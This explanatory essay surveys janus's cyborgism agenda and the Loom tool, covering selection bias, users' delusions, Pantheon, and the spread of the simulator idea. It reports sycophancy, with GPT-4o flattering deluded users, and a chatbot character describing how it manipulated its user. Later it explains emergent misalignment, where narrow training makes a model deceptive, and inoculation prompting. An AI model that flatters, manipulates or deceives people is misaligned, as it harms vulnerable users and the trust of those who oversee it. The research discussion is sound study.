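Loom's records could still matter more than its design. Yao and colleagues suggest, as future work, fine-tuning models on decisions such as "deliberating over potential choices for the next paragraph". A Loom tree records such decisions by a person who knew the subject. Developers can use a model or hire people to judge choices in stories and number puzzles. A few years of choices by good alignment researchers would be harder to replace, so these researchers have more reason to keep their trees private than the software.

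## What can long sessions with a base model do to the user?

Spending months choosing among completions also affects the user. False confidence is the easiest danger to demonstrate, because users can select the completions that agree with them even when most do not. Some users also describe lost sleep, distress and trouble telling their own thoughts from the generated text. The accounts of serious delusion below come from users of chat models, and only some of what went wrong for them can happen in Loom.

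### How choosing can manufacture agreement

Suppose a researcher suspects that a popular safety method will fail, and 20% of a base model's completions favor that view. The chance that at least one of *n* completions favors it is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.2)^n$$

For ten completions, this is 89%. A researcher who keeps whatever feels true will nearly always find a supportive passage and may read it as confirmation.

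| Share of completions that favor the view | At least one in 5 | At least one in 10 | At least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

A researcher who finds at least one supportive completion in ten learns very little, because this is almost as likely when the true share is 20% as when it is 50%. Counting the supportive completions is more informative, since getting exactly two out of ten is about seven times as likely at a share of 20% as at 50%. Even then, the count reflects what people tend to write, which may not be true.

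Keeping a passage also changes the prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of completions are supportive at first, and that each supportive passage the researcher keeps doubles the odds that the next completion will be supportive too. The chance of a supportive completion then rises to 33%, 50%, 67% and, after four passages, 80%. If the researcher stops selecting then, most completions will still be supportive. The researcher's own choices produced this support, even though it looks independent.

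Eliezer Yudkowsky speculated in October 2024 that people who study models by talking to them at length may reinforce their own mistaken ideas about them. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* (July 2025) summarizes his theory in a timeline of the debate. In his account, someone starts with a wrong idea about a model, for instance that it has absorbed the personality of Rasputin. The model writes what the idea predicts, so the person pays closer attention and gradually becomes skilled at producing the effect. No experiment supports the theory, but it only requires a model that continues a text in keeping with its opening, as base models do. If it is right, a person can become skilled at steering a model without understanding it.

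Invented facts make the problem worse. They suited janus, who mostly used GPT to imagine things, but a user who selects completions to support an argument tends to keep convenient inventions. Suppose half of the factual claims in a set of completions are invented. Suppose also that 60% of the invented claims support the user's argument, compared with 20% of the true ones, because the model makes up claims to fit the passage. If the user keeps only supportive claims, three quarters of what they keep is invented. Those claims also fit the argument well, so the user has little reason to doubt them.

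### When the text turns to the machine

As janus's early sessions with GPT-3 improved, the questions that stayed with janus afterwards were increasingly about the machine itself. Characters, including the one who described the "Loom of Time", kept working out that they were in a simulation.

Other users noticed similar themes. In September 2025 Adele Lopez published *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, about strange personas that people had found in chatbots. JD-P, who developed MiniHF, replied in the comments that base models had produced much of the same material years earlier. JD-P and friends had repeatedly seen code-davinci-002 and Llama 2 write about dreams and simulations, black holes, weaving, and stories that refer to themselves as stories. In one sample from September 2023, Llama 2 switched from a third-person narrative to a first-person description of what generating text was like.

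JD-P thinks the models are describing their own unusual position, since a model both reads and writes the text it generates. But JD-P also calls the passages "tropes", and another commenter traced many of them to the SCP Foundation, a large collaborative horror-fiction website whose stories were probably in the models' training data. Generated text also contains odd jumps and contradictions, so a character who notices that something is wrong with the world is a sensible continuation. The user's choices also help produce these passages. janus was sure the Loom passage could not have appeared without the selection that had been "synchronizing the simulation to my mind".

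The recurrence across models suggests that one person's taste doesn't explain everything, although friends who share prompts also share expectations. A first-person passage about being a language model is weak evidence of awareness, because a base model can write an equally convincing confession for a fictional murderer. But the passage seems to be addressed to the reader, so someone who has spent weeks wondering what GPT is can easily mistake it for an answer.

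### Immersion, lost sleep and dark branches

In the comments on *Cyborgism*, Flipnash described building a similar tool with the version-control program git and later shelving it. Flipnash wrote that the barrier between thoughts and text disappeared, much as a player stops noticing the controller in a video game, and that cruel remarks from generated characters hurt in that state. Flipnash also warned that it was easy to lose sleep, especially for someone who felt "the weight of the world" on their shoulders, and that sleep deprivation combined badly with a model's hallucinations.

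Mood persists in the text as well. A base model will probably continue a despairing passage with more despair, and nothing in its training makes it change the subject to comfort the user. Flipnash recommended steering towards solutions, but admitted that this doesn't work for every dark thought. Some, such as the heat death of the universe, are about problems nobody can solve.

janus had experienced the same immersion and found that parallel completions weakened it, although things that felt true could still affect janus, for better or worse. janus also expected the experience to become more absorbing and more troubling as models improved.

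Reading several completions at each branch point makes the user more likely to see something upsetting, a drawback that janus did not mention. Suppose one completion in 1,000 would seriously upset a particular user. At 20 branch points an hour, someone who reads five completions each time sees 4,000 in 40 hours and has a 98% chance of seeing at least one that upsets them. If they read only one each time, the chance is 55%. Each upsetting completion may have less force when it appears beside four alternatives.

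Other commenters disagreed about how worried to be. One had felt "most completely myself" while writing with AI Dungeon, as if it opened up unfamiliar parts of their own mind. Another thought simulators could be addictive for people trying to escape the real world. janus replied that most people using the method for alignment research would not get lost in it, partly because the experience was disturbing and kept reminding them why the problem mattered. This is not very reassuring, because a disturbing reminder that the world may end can also keep someone awake, and Flipnash had warned about this state of mind.

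janus advised people to try cyborgism only if they were psychologically healthy and resilient. janus also denied that long use of language models had driven them mad, joking that they "was already like this before". So the unusual habits of heavy users are poor evidence that the models caused them, since unusual people may be more likely to take up the hobby.

At least one user has reported sudden distress while using what was probably a base model. A commenter on *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI* recalled using GPT-3 in 2020 to simulate an interview with increasingly ridiculous questions, in which the interviewee broke down and started screaming. The commenter feared that they had tortured a sentient being, felt the first symptoms of an anxiety attack, and calmed down only after writing that the interview had been a television prank. OpenAI had not yet announced InstructGPT,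 so the model was either GPT-3 itself or the version in AI Dungeon.

### The man who fell for Charlotte

The post above that comment, from January 2023, is much better known. A software engineer who had studied AI safety for several years wrote it about a time when he had just left a relationship and was feeling low. He prompted a chatbot to play Charlotte, an advanced AI designed to be an ideal girlfriend. Over several days of conversation he fell in love, felt guilty about keeping her confined, and began planning a better system on which she could remember him. His infatuation ended after he restarted the conversation with the same prompt and the character began explaining how she manipulated people.

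He was using Character.AI, whose founders had worked on Google's chatbot LaMDA. The service presents one named character in an ordinary message window, and he rated its answers as he went. His experience is therefore better evidence about a product built for conversation than about a base model in Loom.

It also challenges janus's main argument for Loom. In the comments, janus said that branching breaks the illusion of a person, because a character may lie in one branch and be honest in another, or may change gender. The engineer answered that he had regularly scrolled through several versions of Charlotte's replies, and sometimes told her what she had said in "another parallel thread". He decided that he too would speak differently if somebody sneezed, and that he could still love someone who was confused about her own past. Despite having much experience with branches, janus admitted to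 having intense feelings towards simulated characters and often feeling better understood by them than by almost any human.

In 2024, the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Mind Hacked by AI* returned to the account after news that a 14-year-old boy had died by suicide following long conversations with a Character.AI character. The episode left it to the courts to establish what had happened, and in May 2025 a judge allowed a lawsuit by the boy's mother to proceed. The sequence of events alone can't show what caused his death.

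### Delusions among chatbot users

By 2025 there were many more reports, mostly about ChatGPT. Justis Mills's *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT* (July 2025) quotes a Reddit user who became psychotic about a week after first trying a chatbot. The episode lasted around ten days and ended in a mental health facility, and full recovery took months. The user reported no personal or family history of mental illness. They had been treating the chatbot as conscious as a thought experiment, and realized only later that their leading questions had shaped its answers.

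Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had awakened an AI. The pattern hardly existed before January 2025 and began to spread quickly that April. Users posted chatbot-written manifestos about spirals and recursion, shared prompts for awakening more personas, and sometimes let the AI write all their comments. Nearly all the cases had started with GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. Lopez found that few cases involved psychosis and some seemed harmless, but most of the personas reinforced false beliefs.

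According to Lopez, the strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Lopez formed these impressions from public posts and had no comparison group of similar people who used ChatGPT without trouble. People with dramatic experiences are also more likely to post.

A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* set out to study such personas and ended up in an altered state from April until late June. The commenter described grandiose delusions, little appetite or need for sleep, and breaking an arm without feeling pain. Like the engineer, this person knew what a language model was. They were already short of sleep because of work, which can contribute to such a state, so the chatbot's contribution is unclear. Lopez thought "mania" described the typical case better than "psychosis", and wanted a psychiatrist's opinion.

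Some cases of psychosis would have coincided with chatbot use anyway. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* points out that ChatGPT had about 122 million daily users and that the press likes stories of technology corrupting people. At an assumed rate of one first psychotic episode per 5,000 people each year, about 470 of those users would have one in any given week even if ChatGPT had no effect.

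Chance doesn't explain what the chatbots wrote, though. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in spring 2025 because it flattered users so much that it praised people with obvious delusions for stopping their medication. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had asked in a journal in August 2023 whether chatbots might produce delusions in people prone to psychosis. In June 2025, Futurism reported that Stanford researchers had found "therapist" chatbots encouraging delusions and suicidal thoughts. These findings show that a chatbot can make a bad situation worse, but not how often this happens.

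### What carries over to base models?

Mills blames a fixed character and a tendency to please people, both results of post-training that a base model lacks. Left alone, a base model may follow a user's grand theory with a scornful review, a recipe or a change of speaker. ChatGPT can also draw on earlier chats, which users in Lopez's cases credited with helping their personas develop, whereas a base model has only the prompt as input.

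The ability to infer what kind of text someone is writing comes from pretraining, so base models too tend to continue leading text in the direction it leads. If a user's notebook reads like the diary of an unrecognized genius, the model is likely to continue it with an entry reporting a breakthrough.

A Loom user can also recreate some effects of post-training. Someone who keeps an admiring review and discards a scornful one is doing much the same job as OpenAI's raters, but follows only their own taste. With enough completions, they can get flattery from a model that has no tendency to flatter. They can also keep a character across sessions by saving the passage that introduced it and starting each new session from that passage. People in Lopez's cases used similar saved texts to move their personas from one chatbot to another.

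The biggest change would come from training a model on its user's choices, as the plan for a neocortex prosthesis suggests. One commenter on *Cyborgism* argued that base models can't learn to manipulate people the way a commercial chatbot might, because their predictions never affected their later training data, but noted that training on human feedback would weaken this argument. A model trained to produce whatever one researcher keeps could flatter that researcher more effectively than ChatGPT does.

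Loom users may also be safer because they know what kind of text they are reading. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in reply to Lopez that people spread the spiral texts because of what they believe about them, and that anyone who read the texts as fiction would find them dull. That seems right for most readers, but the engineer and the commenter who studied personas both started out with the correct belief and lost it.

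Loom has so few users that having no recorded harm among them would be weak evidence of safety. If long use seriously harmed one person in 1,000, a group of 500 heavy users would still have a 61% chance of containing no cases.

### Do the precautions work?

The people who recommend precautions mostly rely on their own experience, and janus, Flipnash and Mills did not test their recommendations in trials. The resilience screening janus proposed would probably have missed the Reddit user with no history of illness. People are also bad judges of their own resilience when they are excited and short of sleep. A commenter on the engineer's account suggested that AI safety researchers are especially likely to become addicted because they are so interested in AI, and that they should give up recreational use altogether.

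Parallel branches help counter the illusion that the text had to come out as it did. The engineer's case is the closest thing to a test, and there the alternatives did not dispel the illusion, though he saw them one at a time in a chat window. Branches also offer little protection against a biased prompt, because once 80% of completions agree with the user, five of them side by side look like a consensus.

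A user can instead go back to the root, write one opening for each side of the question, and generate the same number of completions from both. This removes the bias that built up along the branch, but the objections still have to be informative. Mills warns that telling a chatbot to be "brutally honest" makes it attack everything, which is no better than praising everything. The same applies to a base model given the opening of a hostile review. One way to check is to have it review an idea known to be sound. If those objections are just as persuasive, the first set isn't evidence that the user's idea is flawed.

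Outside checks have the best support. Lopez found that people most often recovered when they caught the AI in a blatant lie, which suggests that checkable claims are valuable. Mills advises people to write their idea in a few sentences without an AI and show it to other humans. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2024 using models only with several people present or reading along. But the readers have to be outsiders. When ordinary Reddit communities removed the spiral posts, the posters founded their own, where everyone agreed.

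Time limits are easy to set and would address the sleep loss directly. Some indirect evidence suggests that interruptions help. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, and Lopez saw the spiral posts decline that month. But many users grieved, a campaign brought the model back within days, and the decline may have had other causes. People who need a limit are also the most likely to ignore it, so it would be sensible to have the software or a colleague enforce it.

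Researchers could cheaply test the protection against false confidence by giving volunteers factual questions and a base model whose completions favor the wrong answer about a fifth of the time. One group would see completions side by side, another would see them one at a time, and a third would also have to sample the opposite view from the root. The researchers would then compare how confident each group became in wrong answers.

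## What has cyborgism produced since 2023?

Since 2023, cyborgism has led to a guide for beginners, a few posts and an experimental writing tool called Pantheon. The annual surveys of AI safety research don't credit it with solving an alignment problem. Its most lasting product is probably the simulator idea, which other researchers have developed further.

Kees and janus planned to build more tools like Loom and to train alignment researchers to use them. Neither aim has clearly succeeded. For most of cyborgism, the better explanation is that hardly anybody tried it, rather than that people tried it and it failed.

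### Two training programmes in 2023

In 2023 people worked on cyborgism in two programmes for new researchers. SERI MATS pairs them with mentors, and AI Safety Camp puts them in teams for short projects. The camp team wanted to find better support for janus's hunches by using the models, recording the results, and building tools and datasets that others could try. Kees and two others wrote *The Compleat Cybornaut* that spring as an introduction to the subject.

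By mid-April the team was generating text with code-davinci-002 and refining it with the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. The guide recommends a similar approach, using a base model to suggest many directions and a chat model to develop the best ones, because chat models usually reason better and make fewer factual mistakes. This is a sensible compromise, but it brings back the chat model's preferences, which Kees and janus had wanted to keep out of the process. The team's work also can't show what the base model contributed, because GPT-4 was newer and much more capable than code-davinci-002.

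The team hoped to build a library of prompts for fiction, philosophy, alignment and other fields, so that experts would not have to spend hours finding a prompt that worked. It also planned a worked example about characters who realize they are in a simulation, but left it out to keep the guide short. The guide therefore has plenty of advice about settings, but no example of someone using the method to make progress on an alignment problem.

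The guide also gave a fairly pessimistic view of technical alignment research. It put this work among the subjects where a small mistake can ruin a text, because there are probably few ways to design an aligned AI. It said the models of 2023 could help researchers summarize papers and write up results, but probably could not come up with good theories, theorems or experiments. It predicted that models would be more useful in ethics and governance, where researchers have to draw on many fields. The camp explored moral philosophy, among other subjects, and two posts called *Philosophical Cyborg* followed in June.

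These doubts matter because they came from people who liked the method. They also fit the guide's further observation that users who know less about a subject find it harder to write a good prompt and catch the model's mistakes. A newcomer to alignment may therefore need to learn the field before Loom is much help.

The training itself would have been easy to evaluate, because its goal was for users to predict how a model would continue a text. A test could show trainees an opening with four continuations and ask which one came from the model they had practised with. On 40 such questions, someone who guessed would get about ten right, and would get 16 or more only about 3% of the time. Trainees could take the test before and after a month with Loom.

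The guide reports no test of this kind and doesn't compare participants' research with anyone else's. This part of the plan was hardly tried, and a few months of work by a small group, without measurements, is too little to show that training alignment researchers in this way fails.

### Pantheon

The agenda's main new tool appeared on 8 July 2024. *Pantheon Interface*, by Nicholas Kees and Sofia Vanhanen (2024), describes a program that reverses the roles in Loom, so that the person writes and the model comments.

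The user types a train of thought in short pieces, as if in a diary. Simulated characters called daemons read the thoughts and add questions or remarks while the user keeps writing. Kees and Vanhanen hoped the comments would lead people to think in ways they would not have on their own.

The software picks a daemon at random unless the user asks for one by name. It sends the model the user's thoughts on the current branch, but not the daemons' earlier comments. A default daemon then uses several requests. The first produces a long list of possible comments, and later ones narrow the list until one is left.

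Suppose the user writes, "I keep postponing the experiment because the raters are expensive." The daemon might list "How expensive are they?", "Could you use fewer?" and "Which result would make you drop the project?" The user might see only the third. The user can branch from any earlier thought, as in Loom, or start a new section that hides everything before it from the daemons.

The default model for the daemons was GPT-4o, a chat model. Kees and Vanhanen had intended to rely much more on base models, and spent a long time writing prompts for base-model characters with useful personalities. Some of these prompts worked fairly well until a real user's notes were added. The notes looked nothing like the prompt, and the output always turned into "chaotic nonsense". They also found it hard to invent a document in which a character would have a reason to comment on somebody's notes.

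The finished tool still used one base model to predict the user's next thought. Pantheon ran on OpenAI's API, so this was probably davinci-002 or the smaller babbage-002, the only base models OpenAI then offered to the public. A stronger model might have made better daemons, though strength alone might not have been enough. Someone who lived with janus in the summer of 2023 recalls that even GPT-4's base model was difficult to keep in the role of a helpful assistant.

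This is the clearest example of a failed attempt in cyborgism. The failure doesn't count against Loom, because Loom users shape the text to suit the model. Pantheon was meant to spare its users that effort, but base models could not adapt well enough. Kees and Vanhanen suggested two remedies. Software could rewrite the user's notes to fit naturally into the character's story, or a base model could supply ideas for a chat model to develop. They had experimented a little with the second.

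Because Pantheon's daemons relied on a chat model, they tended to repeat stock responses. To prevent this, the default daemons ranked possible comments partly by how surprising they were. One user looked at the discarded comments and found many that were better than the ones Pantheon chose. That user wanted obvious follow-up questions about specific ideas, which the ranking tended to remove. One of the developers agreed that the ranking often removed good questions and called it "a crude instrument".

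Choosing daemons at random was also a compromise. The developers had tried a program to pick the most suitable one, but it kept picking the same few daemons whatever the user wrote, and their attempts to correct it became increasingly convoluted. Other early users praised the idea, struggled with API keys or disliked the word "daemon".

Kees and Vanhanen found Pantheon especially useful for getting past an empty page and for keeping a train of thought going. Their examples include journaling, personal problems, learning a subject and planning projects, but none is specifically about alignment. They don't report comparing Pantheon with writing notes alone or talking to a chatbot. They estimated that continuous use cost very roughly a dollar an hour, so running the models for a small trial would have been cheap.

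They also released the code under an open license because they judged the possible harm to be minimal. In 2023, by contrast, Kees and janus had considered secrecy. At the time of the release, the developers expected to move on to other projects but still wanted to add support for more models. Vanhanen is now co-founder and chief technology officer of Mosaic Labs.

So cyborgism has a better record of building tools than of training people, especially if we count the many versions of Loom that others wrote. Pantheon does not include the more ambitious tools in the original proposal, such as displays of a model's internal state.

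### How many people worked on it?

By a rough outside estimate, six people were working on cyborgism at the end of 2023. A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* put a question mark beside both the staff count and the funder. It summarized the hoped-for benefit as "more alignment research per year and dollar", named janus and Kees, and listed Pantheon as the year's only output.

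The same survey gives some idea of how small this was:

| Approach | Full-time staff (estimate) | Publicly announced funding, 2023–24 | Outputs listed for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgism | unknown | none listed | 1 |
| Automated alignment research | 10–50 | none listed | 1 |
| Transluce's tools for explaining AI systems | 6 | none listed | 3 |
| AI control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 9 | $6.4 million | 5 |

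The last column is a poor measure of productivity, because automated alignment research also has only one output even though AI companies were paying at least ten people to work on it. Its funding is missing because the companies paid for the work themselves. The survey could not identify a funder for cyborgism.

By 2025 the name "cyborgism" was used mainly to refer to other work, at least in one survey's coverage of models' personalities. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* refers readers to cyborgism from its entry on character training, which means shaping a chat model's personality. It names janus in that entry and in the one on "model psychopathology", the study of strange behavior in language models, a field it estimates has 5 to 20 people. One paper listed in the second entry is about how similar models' answers to open-ended questions are, the problem janus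 described in 2022. Neither entry lists a new paper or post by janus.

These surveys probably miss some of what happened. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and concentrated on papers and blog posts rather than code, tweets or Discord servers. Much of the practical work behind cyborgism took place on a Discord server. The surveys would also miss Loom's role in any idea that a researcher developed with it but published without mentioning it.

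Interest also seems to have declined on LessWrong, where Kees and janus published the proposal. The site's *Cyborgism* tag page still has only a stub introduction. The original post drew 47 comments, the announcement of Pantheon 22, and the beginner's guide two. Several newer posts under the tag are about interface design, so some people kept working on related problems under other names.

### Did it help anyone solve an alignment problem?

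There is no good public example of base models helping with alignment research. janus reported only limited direct help from GPT-3, and *The Compleat Cybornaut* suggests possible uses but doesn't report results. This doesn't show that base models can't help, because hardly anyone has reported seriously trying them on a specific alignment problem and comparing the outcome with ordinary research.

In April 2024 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, published *LLMs for Alignment Research: a safety priority?* He found chat models useful for programming because he could keep pointing out mistakes until the code worked, but he got nothing he could use when he tried to discuss technical alignment research with them. He argued that developers should make their public models better at helping with safety research than with capabilities research.

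Demski's experience supports half of the case for cyborgism, the claim that chat models were poor partners for this kind of thinking. But he wanted developers to improve the models, while Kees and janus wanted researchers to learn to use less trained ones. It is also unclear whether Loom would have solved his problem, since he could not have run its completions to test them, as he could with code.

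Automated alignment research, the approach that Kees and janus opposed, had far more resources than cyborgism. The best-known team pursuing it was OpenAI's Superalignment, whose goal was to build an automated alignment researcher. In July 2023 OpenAI promised the new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but it disbanded the team in May 2024, and Arb Research found no named successor in 2025. Arb Research lists automated alignment research among the teams at Google DeepMind, and reports that most of the industry funds work on using existing models to improve and align later ones.

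A comparison of the two approaches' results would therefore mostly reflect how many people and computers each had. Someone choosing between them needs to know which one gives a single researcher more for a month of work, and the comparison would not show that.

Scientist AI, a project more closely related to cyborgism, did find funding. Led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, it aims to build models that help explain the world but don't act as agents. Researchers could use such a model to speed up science and to check the actions an AI agent proposes. Arb Research estimates that one to ten people work on the project, and lists the Gates Foundation and the British research agency ARIA among its funders.

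Scientist AI, like cyborgism, is an attempt to get useful research from AI without building an agent. However, it requires a new kind of model, while cyborgism relies on existing models and a skilled user. Scientist AI's funding suggests that cyborgism did not stay small simply because nobody would pay for AI without goals. More likely reasons are that cyborgism's authors moved on, that strong base models became hard to get for reasons outside their control, and that chat models kept improving.

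### Where the simulator idea went

janus's account of how language models behave has spread much further than the tools. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, people should judge a description such as "simulator" by whether it helps them predict what a model will do. By that standard, the idea has been useful, although later writers have changed it considerably.

In November 2023, *Nature* published *Role play with large language models*, by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. It applies the idea of role play to chat models, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a model can answer without first settling on one. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the answer, the model may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

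Jan Kulveit gave post-training a larger role in *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (December 2024). His bottom layer is the text predictor. The middle layer is a character, such as Anthropic's Claude, that stays fairly stable across conversations. The top layer consists of stock reactions, such as a standard refusal, which a change of context can often remove. A user who gets past a refusal may therefore still be talking to much the same character, whereas in janus's original simulator account the user might have called up a different one.

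The 2025 survey's website lists Kulveit's post under *Character training and persona steering*, along with *the void* by nostalgebraist. *the void* argues that developers first asked base models to play a kind of AI assistant that did not yet exist, so the models had little to draw on for the character and had to make much of it up.

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic proposed the persona selection model, according to which a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This is a more developed version of the view that a chat model is still a simulator that nearly always produces the same simulacrum.

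This view helps explain a surprising experimental result. As Arb Research summarizes it, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it deceptive or harmful in situations that have nothing to do with that training. Suppose that a model is 95% likely to play a helpful programmer and 5% likely to play a malicious one. A training example then contains code with a hidden security flaw, which the helpful programmer would write 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. The probability that the malicious programmer wrote it is

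$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.01} \approx 72\%$$

If training strengthens whichever character best explains the examples, it will make the model more malicious in general, not just worse at writing secure code.

The same arithmetic shows why a method called inoculation prompting might help. Developers add to the training examples an instruction that asks for the bad behavior. A helpful programmer might write flawed code too when asked. If the helpful and malicious programmers would both do so half the time, the example is no evidence of which one wrote it, and the probability of the malicious programmer stays at 5%. The papers that Arb Research lists report that the method reduces the spread of bad behavior.

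The percentages are invented, and a network need not reason about characters in this way. Other accounts of how training on one behavior affects others may also explain the results. Researchers found these results through ordinary training experiments rather than Loom, so cyborgism deserves at most some credit for the idea that makes them easier to understand.

Kulveit criticized the persona selection model in a comment, calling it a nice summary of what cyborgists had thought about two years earlier and saying that it did not fit models with character training very well. Another commenter defended it, pointing out that it drew on recent research and included new experiments.

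They disagree partly about how much developers can add after pretraining. If post-training mainly selects a character, that character should resemble people and fictional characters in the pretraining text, and a suitable document should bring back other characters fairly easily. If long training builds something new, some of its habits should persist even when the model writes other characters. Researchers could test this by giving the same stories to versions of a model saved at successive stages of training and measuring how much of the assistant's behavior remains in the other characters. They could run a small version of this test on Olmo 3, but its developers may not have trained its character as heavily as a company like Anthropic trains Claude's.

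The simulator idea still works well for base models, but how useful it is for the most heavily trained chat models remains unsettled. janus now mostly studies the personalities and welfare of chat models, where this question matters most.

That work is hard for an outsider to follow. When someone in the discussion of the persona selection model asked what to read to catch up, another commenter answered that people mostly catch up by talking in person. In a comment on *The Compleat Cybornaut*, janus had also mentioned several unpublished posts that develop the simulator idea further. The ideas in those conversations and drafts may be good, but other researchers can't test them until someone publishes them.
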